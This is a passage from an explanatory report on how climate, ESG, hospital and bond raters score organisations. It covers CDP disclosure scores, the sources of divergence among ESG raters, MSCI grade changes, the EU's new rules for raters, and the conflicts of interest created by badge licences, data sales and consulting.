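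Cohen and colleagues found that after top emitters disclosed to CDP, investors were more likely to engage with them and held less of their stock. Both are responses to the data, but neither necessarily reduces emissions. Investors can also withdraw their pressure. In February 2024, the asset management arms of JPMorgan and State Street and the bond investor Pimco all left Climate Action 100+.

### How companies can improve the answers

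Temple's business school and Columbia raised their ranks with false data that outsiders later exposed. CDP relies just as heavily on self-reported data, and its figures are harder to check than a countable one like class size because companies usually estimate their scope 3 emissions by multiplying what they buy and sell by standard emission factors.

In 2021, Patrick Callery and Jessica Perkins published evidence of what they call "false accounts" in companies' responses to CDP. Their work matters because CDP is an intermediary, and an investor who reads only the letter grade CDP gives a company will not notice when two answers in its response are inconsistent. For example, if a company says that efficiency projects saved 50,000 tons, but its emissions fell by only 10,000 while its output stayed flat, it ought to explain the other 40,000.

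Companies can often understate their emissions without saying anything false. Lena Klaaßen and Christian Stoll (2021) estimated that the corporate reports of 56 technology companies left out about half of their emissions, mainly because the companies had drawn the boundaries of scope 3 narrowly or skipped whole categories. A study of large French companies by Florence Depoers and colleagues (2016) found that they gave lower emissions in their own reports than they gave to CDP. This is mildly encouraging about CDP, since companies seem to report more completely when they answer a detailed questionnaire, but it also shows that a company's reported emissions can depend on where it publishes them.

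Restating data can change a company's emissions trend. A company that emitted 100,000 tons in its base year and emits 95,000 now has cut emissions by 5%. If it later decides that its base-year emissions were really 110,000 tons, the cut becomes 14%. Some restatements have good reasons. Under accounting standards, for example, companies should recalculate base-year emissions after selling a factory so that they don't count the sale as a reduction. But a company is also more likely to look for mistakes when correcting them would help it.

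Renewable energy certificates create another gap between reported and actual emissions. A company that buys them can claim that a certain amount of its electricity came from sources such as wind farms, and so report lower scope 2 emissions. The wind farm would usually have produced the same electricity without the sale. Anders Bjørn and colleagues (2022) studied 115 companies with science-based targets and estimated that 42% of the companies' promised scope 2 reductions would not lower actual emissions if they kept relying on certificates as they had from 2015 to 2019.

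CDP also awards points for policies. Baran Doda and colleagues (2016) used CDP data to test whether commonly reported management practices, such as setting targets and giving managers incentives to meet them, are associated with lower emissions later. They found little convincing evidence of this. Their data came from early in CDP's history, and a practice may take years to show results. But the finding matters for the grades, because evidence of management separates a B from a C. Similarly, in the hospital studies, hospitals' own accounts of their safety practices failed to predict patients' outcomes.

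An industry has developed to help companies answer the questionnaires. BSI, a standards and certification company, advises clients that a better score does not require dozens of new sustainability projects and that missing a single essential criterion can cap the grade. ClimateSeed's *CDP 2026 what are the key changes for your next disclosure* advertises software that predicts a company's score from its draft answers. A company can use such a tool to find real gaps in its climate plans or to reword the same facts until the predicted grade improves.

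### What CDP says and what it has changed

CDP says that its scores show the action a company reports taking and are not, on their own, a comprehensive measure of how sustainable or "green" it is. It does not claim that an A means low emissions. It defends the method as a series of steps, in which a company first measures, then understands, then manages. This is a reasonable defense of giving points for process, because a company that has never measured its emissions can't manage them well. The evidence that companies keep improving is mixed. In 2022, 66% of companies with grades from D− to A− did not improve their score, according to CDP Turkey (2022).

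In 2024 CDP tightened its climate grading by extending essential criteria, which had previously applied only to an A, to the awareness, management and leadership levels. The number of climate As still rose from 346 in 2023 to 751 in 2025, even though the criteria were stricter. The whole A List grew by more than 70% in a single year, according to ESG Today's *CDP Reports 70% Jump in Companies Awarded Top Sustainability Reporting Scores*. Companies may have improved their climate work to meet the published criteria, or they may have learned which answers score well. Readers can't tell which from the scores, because the scores are based on those same answers.

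The 2026 changes mostly widen the questionnaire. KPMG's *CDP releases 2026 questionnaires and deadlines* (2026) lists new questions on oceans and broader coverage of forests. CDP has added cocoa, coffee and rubber to the products it scores, but it does not yet score answers on oceans, plastics or biodiversity. Small and medium-sized companies can earn an A for climate for the first time, under easier rules. CDP warns that this A is not equivalent to a large company's, but a customer who sees only the letter could easily miss the difference.

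In July, CDP (2026) also introduced an AI tool that drafts answers from a company's existing reports for its staff to check. CDP says that companies in early tests spent 40% less time preparing and improved the depth and coverage of their answers by 60%. In the disclosure models, some companies that had stayed silent begin to disclose when it takes less effort, so the tool could raise participation more than another letter from investors would. But CDP awards points for complete answers at the lowest level of its score, so a company that had left questions blank could now gain points there without changing its practices.

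Outsiders have lost one of their best ways to check companies' answers. Until the end of 2024, anyone with a CDP login could read a limited number of public responses, usually 20. Now journalists have to ask CDP's press office, and most other outsiders need a data licence. Thaddeus found Columbia's errors by comparing its figures with public documents. To check a company on the A List the same way, an outsider would first have to get its answers from CDP or the company.

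## ESG ratings: why they diverge and whether companies respond

ESG ratings score a company on environmental, social and governance matters, such as carbon emissions, factory injuries and whether the chief executive also chairs the board, whereas CDP's questionnaires cover only the environment. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, trace the business to 1983, when Eiris began rating companies. KLD Research & Analytics followed in the United States in 1990. The early customers were specialists, including religious organizations that wanted to screen their investments. Larger firms have since bought many of the early raters. MSCI, which also builds stock indexes, bought KLD in 2010, and Moody's and S&P Global, best known for credit ratings, each bought an ESG rater in 2019. By 2022 there were more than 140 raters worldwide, according to *Peer Groups Matter* (2026).

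Fund managers use the ratings to decide which stocks a "sustainable" fund may hold. Some companies tie executive pay or loan terms to ESG measures. Investors pay for most ESG ratings, but many raters also do business with the companies they rate.

### Harm to the world or risk to the company

An ESG rating can measure a company's effect on the world or its own financial exposure. For example, a bottling plant in a dry region may take water that its neighbors need, and a drought or a new water charge may cut the plant's profits. If the local government gives water away and is unlikely to stop, the plant could do great harm and face little financial risk.

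*The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (2023), by Florian Berg, Florian Heeb and Julian Kölbel, describes how MSCI rates companies' financial exposure to environmental, social and governance issues. MSCI scores companies on 37 "key issues," such as carbon emissions and corruption. For each issue, it judges how exposed the company is and how well the company manages the risk. It then weights the issues by their financial importance, compares the total with those of other companies in the same industry, and puts the result on a scale from 0 to 10. MSCI divides this scale into seven equal bands, graded from CCC to AAA.

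MSCI compares companies within an industry, so an oil company can earn a AAA by managing its risks better than other oil companies do. A company's grade can also rise without any change in its conduct, if MSCI decides that its risks have fallen or that an issue matters less, or if its competitors get worse. A saver who buys a fund of highly rated companies to reduce pollution could easily misunderstand what the grades mean.

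### How far six raters disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* is the most detailed study of why ESG ratings diverge. Berg and colleagues obtained the 2014 ratings from KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI, along with the 709 indicators behind them. The six raters had 924 companies in common.

The correlation between pairs of raters' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The researchers calculated a correlation of 0.99 for credit ratings, using older data. Raters agreed most about the environment, with an average correlation of 0.53, and least about governance, at 0.30. A company in Sustainalytics' top tenth could score below average with another rater.

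Some disagreement among ESG raters is natural because no single event can settle whether a company is "good at ESG," whereas a credit rating predicts one event, default. Berg and colleagues examined how much of the disagreement came from different views of what matters and how much from measuring the same thing differently.

The raters organize their indicators in incompatible ways, so the researchers sorted all 709 into 64 categories of their own. They created a category whenever at least two raters had an indicator for the same attribute, and gave each indicator that only one rater used its own category. The water category, for example, had 11 indicators from all six raters, covering topics such as recycling, water use and management programs. Only ten categories had indicators from every rater, and taxes and lobbying were not among them.

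They then averaged each rater's indicators within a category to get a category score. The raters' exact weights were not all available, so the researchers estimated them with a regression that looked for the weights that best reproduced each published rating:

rating = sum of (weight × category score)

This simple formula accounted for 79% of the variation in MSCI's ratings and 90% to 99% for the other five raters. It fits MSCI's ratings less well because MSCI's weights differ by industry.

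### Scope, measurement and weight

With category scores and weights in hand, Berg and colleagues could split the gap between any two ratings of a company into three parts. Scope divergence comes from categories that only one of the raters covers. Measurement divergence comes from different scores in a category that both cover. Weight divergence comes from giving those shared categories different importance. For raters A and B:

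scope = (A's weights × A's scores, in categories only A covers) − (B's weights × B's scores, in categories only B covers)

measurement = common weights × (A's scores − B's scores), in shared categories

weight = (A's weights − common weights) × A's scores − (B's weights − common weights) × B's scores, in shared categories

Each line is the sum of its products over the categories. The common weights are the single set that best fits both raters' ratings. Because the measurement line uses these weights for both raters, only their scores can cause a difference in it.

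Suppose two raters, A and B, score the same invented company in standard deviations above or below the average company. A judges labor practices by staff turnover, and B by the number of lawsuits from workers.

| Category | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor practices | +1.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.3 |
| Climate policy | +0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lobbying | +1.0 | 0.2 | not covered | none |
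| Taxes | not covered | none | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Rating** | **1.10** | | **0.30** | |

A's rating is 0.80 higher. If the common weights for labor and climate are 0.4 each, the gap divides as follows:

| Part | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 0.2 × 1.0 − 0.2 × (−0.5) | 0.30 |
| Measurement | 0.4 × (1.5 − 0.5) + 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.5) | 0.40 |
| Weight | (0.1 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 0.5) − (−0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) | 0.10 |
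| Total | | 0.80 |

To summarize all 924 companies, the researchers calculated how closely each part moved with the total gap:

share of a part = covariance of the part with the total gap / variance of the total gap

On average over the 15 pairs of raters, measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. The three shares add up to 100%, and a share can be negative if that source of divergence tends to offset the others.

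MSCI raises scope's share in these averages, because it scores how exposed a company is to each issue and the other raters have no equivalent scores. Without the five pairs that include MSCI, the averages are about 67% for measurement, 23% for scope and 10% for weight. Weights matter little with or without MSCI, as in the simulations where random weights left most top hospitals in the top group.

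Measurement divergence is large even for plain facts. Whether one person is both chief executive and chair of the board is public record, but the raters' scores for it had a correlation of only 0.59. On lobbying, Sustainalytics' and Moody's scores were negatively correlated, so a company that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

The split between measurement, scope and weight depends on the categories and the statistical method. Sustainalytics had 21 indicators for supply chains and S&P Global had three, so the two were probably looking at different aspects of a supply chain. The method counts this as a difference in measurement, although one could call it a difference in scope within the category. With a broader set of 26 categories, measurement's share rose to 60%, and under an alternative statistical method scope was as important as measurement. Weight contributed little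 in every version.

### The rater effect

Berg and colleagues found that a company with a high score from a rater in one category tends to get high scores from the same rater in others. They call this the rater effect, and psychologists know it as the halo effect. It means an investor who averages several raters can't cancel out measurement errors as reliably as if the errors were random.

Knowing which company a category score belonged to explained 22% of the variation in scores. Adding the company's general standing with each rater raised this to 38%. When the analysis also accounted for how the company did in each category, adding that standing raised the figure from 47% to 62%, so the rater effect explains about 15% of the variation.

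One possible cause is that raters assign analysts to companies rather than to topics, so an analyst who admires a company may rate both its safety record and its water policy too favorably. The researchers learned of another possible cause from talking to S&P Global. Some raters won't give a company a good score on an indicator unless it has answered the question about it, however well it performs. A company that skips many questions then gets low scores in many categories, much as hospitals that skipped Leapfrog's survey did.

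### Why more disclosure can mean more disagreement

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. Making companies publish more, so that raters have less to guess about, may therefore not reduce the disagreement.

Disclosure can make raters disagree more. If a company publishes nothing about injuries, two raters may both give it a low default score, and so they agree. Suppose the company then reveals that injuries fell from five per hundred workers to three, while the industry average is two. A rater that looks at progress will raise its score, but one that compares the company with its industry will not. The unraveling argument depends on buyers recognizing good news, but for much ESG data there is no agreement on what counts as good news.

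Companies that disclose a lot also tend to be large and complicated, which could make them harder to rate. The published version of the paper (2022) therefore looks at what happened when governments made disclosure compulsory, and the result held. It also reports that raters disagree more about outcomes than about policies. The correlations between raters' scores in *Aggregate Confusion* fit this, averaging 0.55 for companies' environmental policies, 0.38 for energy and 0.36 for water.

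### Do companies with bad ratings improve?

The best-known evidence that companies respond to ratings comes from Chatterji and Toffel (2010), *How firms respond to being rated*. They used KLD's decision to start rating many more American companies, chosen by size rather than environmental record. Newly rated companies that got a poor environmental rating later cut their toxic emissions more than unrated or better-rated companies did. The researchers expected the strongest responses from companies that could improve cheaply or had more to gain.

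KLD's expansion explains why companies were rated, but not why some were rated poorly. Companies with poor ratings often had unusually high pollution, some of which might have fallen even without the ratings. The emissions data have the advantage of not coming from KLD. American factories must report releases of hundreds of chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency, which can fine them for not complying.

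Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, used the same expansion to test whether companies also respond when their competitors are rated. They studied 252 companies from 2000 to 2004 and identified each company's competitors by comparing product descriptions in annual filings. They then compared each company with itself in other years and found that its emissions were about 6.6% lower when the share of its competitors with a KLD rating rose by one percentage point.

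That average hides large differences:

| Company's own rating | Did emissions fall as KLD rated more competitors? |
|---|---|
| Poor | only in highly competitive or highly regulated industries |
| Good, mixed or neutral | yes, in every setting tested |
| None | only in highly regulated industries |

The first and last rows weaken the case for replacing regulation with ratings. Companies with poor ratings responded to rated competitors only where customers could easily leave or regulators were already watching.

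The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Taken literally, 6.6% per point means ten more points would cut emissions by half. Sharkey and Bromley used the logarithm of emissions, which exaggerates changes at companies that emit very little. KLD also rated the biggest companies first, so a company's share of rated competitors depended partly on their size. The researchers got similar results after adjusting for this, but they describe the differences between industries as preliminary.

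A favorable rating may even do harm. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, that found companies with favorable ratings performed worse afterward. A company that knows it has done well may shift its attention elsewhere.

### What happens when MSCI changes a grade

Most ESG raters hope to influence companies through their investors. *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* examines how grade changes affect investors and then companies' conduct, using 4,679 changes in MSCI's grades for American companies between 2013 and 2020. The researchers compared each company before and after its grade changed, and against companies whose grades had not changed at the time.

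| | After a downgrade | After an upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Stake held by ESG funds, two years later | 13.1% lower | 17.1% higher |
| Largest abnormal stock return | −3.78%, after 19 months | +2.62%, after 22 months |
| Capital spending | no significant change | no significant change |
| Environmental and social practices | no significant change | no significant change |
| Governance practices | somewhat better | somewhat worse |

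Investors reacted to downgrades, but slowly. If a downgrade contained news about a company's prospects, traders would have sold within days, so the researchers infer that fund managers mostly use the grades to comply with their funds' ESG rules. The funds also reacted about as strongly whether or not the company's own practices had changed much.

These funds seem too small to have moved share prices so far on their own. In September 2020 they owned only about 0.03% of an average company. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $3 million, and a 13.1% cut would mean selling about $400,000 of stock over two years. Other investors who use MSCI's grades but don't have words such as "ESG" or "sustainable" in their funds' names may account for the rest. Scandals in the news could have caused both the downgrade and the fall in price, but the researchers checked for them and found that they didn't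 explain the result.

Companies responded much less. A lower share price should make it more expensive for a company to raise money and expand, but the study found no sign that downgraded companies invested less. Only governance practices changed, perhaps because adding an independent director costs less than rebuilding a factory. Even this change may not be entirely real, because the researchers measured governance with MSCI's own scores. A company whose score is unusually low one year partly by chance is more likely to be downgraded, and its score is likely to recover the next year whatever its managers do.

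Sustainalytics provided another test when it changed its method, because companies' ratings moved even though the companies had not changed. Rzeźnik, Hanley and Pelizzon (2022), in *Investor Reliance on ESG Ratings and Stock Price Performance*, found that a typical change in rating moved a stock's monthly return by about 1%, mainly because small investors relied blindly on the ratings. The effect was temporary. Companies whose share prices fell responded by buying back shares, which supports the price but does nothing for the environment or workers.

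### How disagreement weakens the incentive

Berg and colleagues argue that divergence leaves companies with mixed signals about which improvements will pay off. Suppose six raters each guide a sixth of the money that follows ESG ratings, and a $4 million safety program would add $6 million to a company's value if all six rewarded it. The company would go ahead. If only three rewarded it, the gain would be $3 million and the company would have no financial reason to act. It may also work on whatever its bonus plan measures, which may not be what any of the raters value.

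Disagreement among raters is less of a problem in practice, at least in the United States, because MSCI dominates. *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* compared five raters and found that only changes in MSCI's scores affected what ESG funds owned. A company that wants these funds' money can ignore the other raters. But it has an incentive to improve only what MSCI measures, and since MSCI rates financial risk, that may not include harm to other people.

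### Points for policies

Serafeim, who co-wrote the disclosure study, acknowledges in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *ESG* that most ESG measures have recorded companies' activities, not their outcomes. Raters therefore face an awkward choice, because they agree most about policies, which are also what companies can most easily produce on paper.

KLD's ratings listed environmental "concerns," such as hazardous waste and regulatory problems, separately from "strengths," such as recycling and pollution prevention. In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that the concerns summarized past pollution fairly well and that companies with more concerns polluted slightly more in later years. The strengths did not accurately predict pollution or violations.

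### Rewritten scores and held grades

Ratings for past years can also change. *Is History Repeating Itself?* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021) compared copies of Refinitiv's historical scores downloaded at different times and found that scores for the same company and year had changed. *Discussion of "Rewriting History II"* (Liang, 2021) summarizes an early version of that paper, which compared downloads from September 2018 and September 2020. The score was lower in the later copy in 87% of cases.

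According to *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (2024), much of this rewriting came from a new method that Refinitiv adopted in 2020, mainly to change how it treated data that companies had not reported. Applying a new method to earlier years is defensible, since otherwise a company's score would jump when the method changed. But the researchers found that the rewriting continued afterward, and Liang notes that Refinitiv often did not announce it.

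The rewriting matters to anyone who uses past scores to test an investment strategy. Companies with higher ESG scores had better stock returns in the rewritten data, but not in the original data that investors had at the time. A fund manager could have used the rewritten data to advertise a strategy that no one could have followed. Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?* reports that a Refinitiv spokesperson rejected the study's claims.

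MIT Sloan's *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* (2026) describes a July 2026 working paper in which Berg and three other researchers reconstructed the scores that MSCI's published rules would have produced for about 16,000 companies a year between 2014 and 2022. The published scores clustered just short of the cutoffs between grades, but the scores before review by MSCI's committees did not. The researchers conclude that the committees often kept companies from crossing a cutoff, perhaps to spare clients the cost of reshuffling their portfolios. Of 129,702 annual cases that the committees reassessed, 24.3% led to a new grade, and upgrades outnumbered downgrades by almost two to one.

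Keeping a grade unchanged can be sensible when a score has barely crossed a threshold, because the change may be noise. The committees also seem to have considered competitors' ratings, since they made larger adjustments when MSCI's grade would otherwise have differed from them. The researchers tested this with another major rater's scores, which had been rewritten in 2020. MSCI's adjustments followed the original scores, not the rewritten ones, which suggests that its committees were reacting to the competitor itself. If raters copy one another, greater agreement between them would not mean that they had become more accurate.

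The researchers also estimate that stocks fell by an average of 2.8% in the year after a downgrade went through, but did not fall when the committee had suppressed one. MIT Sloan presents the suppressed downgrades as warnings that never reached the market. However, stocks may fall after downgrades because funds with ESG rules have to sell them. In that case, suppressing a downgrade prevented those sales and did not necessarily hide bad news.

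### Rules for the raters

Until recently, almost anyone could sell an ESG rating. In 2021 the international association of securities regulators recommended that its members pay more attention to the raters. Japan introduced a voluntary code the next year, and India began to require registration in 2023. The European Union adopted the most far-reaching rules, its regulation on ESG rating activities, in November 2024 and has applied them since July 2, 2026.

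A company that sells ESG ratings in the EU now needs authorization from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which also supervises credit rating agencies. Firms based outside the EU can qualify by other routes, for example by having an authorized EU company endorse their ratings. Small raters get lighter rules for a limited time. ESMA can fine a rater up to 10% of its annual revenue.

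The regulation makes raters publish their methods and main data sources. They must state whether a rating covers the company's financial risks, its effect on the world, or both. A rater that combines environmental, social and governance factors into one score must disclose the weight of each. The regulation also limits conflicts of interest. For instance, the legal entity that issues the ratings may not sell consulting services, though another company in the same group may.

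The EU rules do not tell raters what to measure or how. ESMA and national authorities may not interfere with the content of a rating or its method, so two authorized raters can still give the same company opposite scores. The rules exclude some products, including raw ESG data and ratings that a financial firm makes only for its own use. Berg and colleagues had suggested that regulators require raters to map their data onto a common set of categories, which would make disagreements easier to trace, but the EU did not require this. Raters already active in the EU had until November to apply for authorization, so it is too early to tell whether the rules have changed the ratings.

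No law requires companies to have ESG ratings, but the EU now controls who may sell them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission came to do for some credit ratings.

### The case for different opinions

Like hospital raters, ESG raters reply that their users want different things, and they compare their disagreements to stock analysts' conflicting buy and sell recommendations. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) criticize the raters but oppose standardizing ESG ratings, because this would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate, and would discourage research into better ones. They also think the existing scores contain a useful signal despite the noise, particularly about stock returns.

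As with hospitals, the raters' defense works for differences in scope and weight but is much weaker for differences in measurement. *Aggregate Confusion* attributes 44% of the divergence to scope and weight combined.

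## Who pays the raters: badge licences, data sales and consulting

Anyone can look up a hospital's Leapfrog grade or a car's crash rating for free, so raters have to fund their work in other ways. They have five main sources of income, and each gives them a reason to bias their ratings in a particular direction.

| Who pays | Example | What the money encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Readers and advertisers | *Consumer Reports* has subscribers; US News sells advertising | lists that people want to read, and new ones every year |
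| Users of the data | investors who subscribe to MSCI's ESG ratings | grades that suit the users, and data that others can't see |
| The rated party | hospitals that license a badge; companies that issue bonds | high grades and many winners |
| Donors | foundations, which also fund scorecards of AI developers | findings that serve the donors' cause |
| Members | the insurers behind IIHS; the employers behind Leapfrog | attention to whatever costs the members money |

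The categories overlap. US News sells advertising to some of the hospitals it ranks, so its advertisers are also rated parties.

A rater with an incentive to be generous isn't necessarily biased, since it may resist the incentive, if only because a badge that everyone knows is for sale is worth very little. Researchers have tested for this bias much more thoroughly in bond and ESG ratings than in hospital ratings.

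### Why badges multiply

A badge licence is a paid right to use a rater's logo or award in advertising. Only winners buy one, so a rater earns more if it has more winners. But a badge is worth less to a hospital when its competitors have it too.

Suppose a city has four hospitals. If a rater names one the best, that hospital might pay $50,000 for the badge. If the rater gives all four the same badge, none can use it to stand out, and each might pay only $5,000, or $20,000 in total. But if the rater makes separate lists for heart surgery, cancer, hip replacement and maternity care, and each hospital comes first in one, each might pay $30,000, or $120,000 in total. The rater earns the most by adding categories, which is also harder to criticize than lowering its standards.

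US News's recent changes fit this pattern, though they have other explanations. Advisory Board (2025) reports that 13% of more than 4,400 hospitals, or about 570, earned a Best Hospitals designation that year. In 2026 the share rose to 16%, or about 720 hospitals, and US News introduced regional rankings by specialty (Advisory Board, 2026). US News says that most patients choose a hospital close to home, which is true and a good reason to publish local lists. The new formula also helped small hospitals. The Lown Institute, which has criticized US News's choice of hospitals, also licenses badges, for a top-five place or an A on any of its metrics, according to its press kit (Lown Institute, 2025).

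Awards from disreputable raters may be little more than sales pitches. Chicago Health warns of companies that tell a hospital it has made a "top 100" list and then charge it a steep fee for the logo.

### What hospitals pay for

Healthgrades and Leapfrog let hospitals announce an award in a press release for free but charge them to advertise with the logo. In the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Covering hospital ratings?*, a Healthgrades representative says that the fee applies when a hospital wants to put the brand on a bus or a billboard. Leapfrog's fee depends on the size of the hospital, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership. The known prices come mostly from hospitals and journalists:

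| Logo | Reported price | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthgrades | $10,000 to $15,000 a year, one hospital system | 2005 | Association of Health Care Journalists |
| Healthgrades | $145,000, quoted by NYU Langone | 2013 | PBS NewsHour |
| US News | about $50,000, quoted by NYU Langone | 2013 | PBS NewsHour |
| US News | $42,000 a year, Children's Mercy Hospital | 2014 | Healthcare Dive |
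| Leapfrog | $5,000 to $12,500 | 2012 | HealthLeaders |
| Leapfrog | $5,500 to $17,600 | later | American Association for Physician Leadership |

Most of these figures are more than ten years old. US News would not tell reporters what it charged, and the University of Kansas Hospital said its contract prevented it from disclosing the price. Hospitals still buy the badges. Keck Medicine of USC instructs staff to remove its *U.S. News & World Report* badges from all media when the current licence ends on July 16, 2027. A hospital that has built its advertising around a badge will need to pay again, and may need to win again, to keep using it.

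Raters also sell data. US News offers hospitals a subscription called Hospital Data Insights. SHSMD's *U.S. News Hospital Data Insights*, a listing aimed at hospital marketers, advertises more than 2,700 ranking factors and other data, many of which US News has never made public. Subscribers can compare themselves with any of about 2,000 eligible hospitals. This gives US News a reason to hold some data back, because hospitals would have less reason to pay for figures they could download for free.

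Consulting also gives raters a reason to keep their methods obscure. When a formula is vague or changes every year, a hospital can't easily calculate its own score or see what to improve, so it has more reason to hire someone who understands the formula, and the rater's own staff understand it best. Healthgrades sometimes sells its logo together with consulting on how to improve performance. Truven Health Analytics, which published the "100 Top Hospitals" list, also offered consulting. One of its executives told PBS NewsHour that the list earned no money but gave the company "a lot of visibility."

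Raters can also have good reasons to change their criteria, as IIHS does when nearly every car passes a test. Healthgrades' critics complained that nobody could replicate its method. A rater that wanted to sell advice would have reason to keep its method private, but so would one that wanted to stop competitors from copying it.

### Where Leapfrog draws the line

Leapfrog's finances are easier to examine because it publishes many of its prices. Under The Leapfrog Group's *Health System Support Subscription* (2025), a hospital chain pays $2,750 to $20,350 a year for data on its own hospitals, depending on how many it has. Insurers and software companies can license the grades to show to their customers. Leapfrog says it makes no profit on these data fees and uses them to cover the cost of the survey and grades.

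After the five Florida hospitals sued in 2025, The Leapfrog Group (2025) also said that it had never sold anyone consulting services on quality improvement, but it now sells something close to that. The Leapfrog Group's *Custom Benchmarking* offers an $820 report comparing a hospital with others, and a new $4,900 version in which a Leapfrog expert identifies "problem spots and opportunities for strategic improvement" and spends an hour presenting them to the hospital's leaders. A hospital would probably use this as advice on raising its score, though Leapfrog may see it as explaining data. The Leapfrog Group's *Leapfrog Certified Coach Program* also offers training as a "Leapfrog Certified Coach" for $995.

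The three raters defend their independence in different ways. Healthgrades says that hospitals have to earn their awards. US News says it gives "no weight to financial considerations." Leapfrog has the strongest defense because it publishes its calculations and the data behind each grade, so anyone could notice if it had raised one hospital's score as a favor.

A rater that publishes its calculations can still choose a rule that brings in money. When Leapfrog began giving very low scores to hospitals that skipped its survey, a colleague of Patrick Romano, a physician on Leapfrog's expert panel, called the change "blackmail." Romano replied by email that it was "a simple business decision," according to the trial order filed with the Eleventh Circuit. He was an outside adviser, so his email shows how he understood the decision, but not necessarily why Leapfrog made it. Florida's attorney general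 has since sued Leapfrog over its grades and what *Florida sues hospital rating group over allegedly misleading safety grades* (Gay, 2026) calls "accolade sales."

### San Francisco investigates US News

On June 20, 2023, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent US News a letter titled *Concerns with U.S. News & World Report Hospital Rankings* (Chiu, 2023). He questioned its ranking method in detail and asked for evidence that it was "the global authority in hospital rankings," as it advertised. He also demanded that it disclose which hospitals paid it, and cited a *Washington Post* report that "best of" badges had brought in 15% of the company's revenue in 2013.

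Chiu relied on guidance from the Federal Trade Commission, which requires anyone who endorses a product to disclose a connection to the seller that the audience wouldn't expect. He argued that calling a hospital one of the best is an endorsement, and that few patients would expect the hospital to be paying US News. He also asked whether US News owned part of Doximity, which distributes the US News physician survey, because US News would then profit when more doctors joined Doximity.

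US News replied that the letter infringed its freedom of expression. In January 2024 Chiu issued two subpoenas for the name of every hospital that had paid for badges, data, advertising or "featured" placement, and the amount each had paid. US News sued him in federal court the day before its answers were due. It argued that the subpoenas violated the First Amendment and California's law protecting reporters from having to reveal unpublished information.

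In *U.S. News & World Report, L.P. v. David Chiu, et al* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the lawsuit on May 7, 2024, because it had come too early. The court explained that Chiu could not enforce the subpoenas himself. He would have to ask a state court to enforce them, where US News could raise all its objections, and US News would face no penalty unless it disobeyed that court's order. The ruling therefore left open whether a city can make a publisher explain its rankings or name its customers.

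US News appealed, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, but settled with the San Francisco City Attorney on April 25, 2025. Under the terms listed in the City Attorney's *City Attorney reaches settlement with U.S. News & World Report* (2025), US News had to state on its main hospital page and its ranking lists that it may earn revenue from some hospitals, and link to a page explaining how. It also agreed to publish an op-ed by City Attorney Chiu, which appeared that August. The announced terms don't require it to disclose which hospitals pay or how much.

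That list would have helped researchers test the rankings for bias. They could have checked whether hospitals rise after they start buying data or advertising, which hospitals can do without having won anything. Comparing hospitals that pay with those that don't would be misleading, because only winners can buy badges, so paying hospitals would rank higher even in an honest ranking. Chiu's letter shows that US News had an incentive to favor some hospitals and had not told readers about it, but Chiu does not allege that any hospital bought a better rank.

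### How climate and ESG raters earn money from companies

CDP charges many companies a fee to respond to its questionnaires. Consultancies and software firms also pay to become "accredited solutions providers," which help companies measure their emissions or prepare their answers. The responding companies' fees don't depend on their grades, so CDP has a stronger interest in getting many responses than in giving high scores. Still, companies that keep getting bad grades may stop responding. A long questionnaire that changes every year also makes the accredited firms' help more valuable, whether or not CDP intends this.

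EcoVadis, which rates suppliers on behalf of large buyers, charges the suppliers a subscription and awards medals to the best. A supplier often can't refuse, because an important customer has asked for the rating. This reduces the usual concern that a rated company will switch to a more generous rater.

Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) rates companies' governance for investors, while another part of the business sells companies tools and advice for improving it. ISS says a firewall separates the two. A company might still buy the advice hoping for better treatment, even if the raters never find out it is a customer.

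Accounting firms could face the same conflict. *Navigating New Waters*, a working paper about auditors that rate companies, identifies Deloitte China as the only accounting firm that had begun offering ESG ratings. An auditor knows its clients well and might rate them more accurately than an outsider would, but it also wants to keep them as clients.

### What bond ratings show about bias

Economists have studied these conflicts longest in bond ratings. Moody's and S&P originally sold their ratings to investors. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and S&P did the same in 1974. Because they switched at different times, researchers could compare ratings of the same bonds when investors paid and when issuers paid.

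In 2012, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie published a comparison of Moody's and S&P's bond ratings before and after S&P began charging issuers. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. The gap disappeared after S&P switched because S&P's ratings rose, but only for bonds where its conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in higher fees. This is strong evidence that the source of payment affected the ratings, since a general change in how S&P judged risk should have raised other bonds' ratings too.

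More competition among raters doesn't necessarily help. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. An issuer with more agencies to choose from can put more pressure on each of them. Hospital raters face a milder version of this pressure, because hospitals can choose whose badge to buy, though not who rates them.

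### Commercial ties and shared owners in ESG ratings

Since no default ever exposes an inflated ESG score, researchers look for bias by comparing raters with one another.

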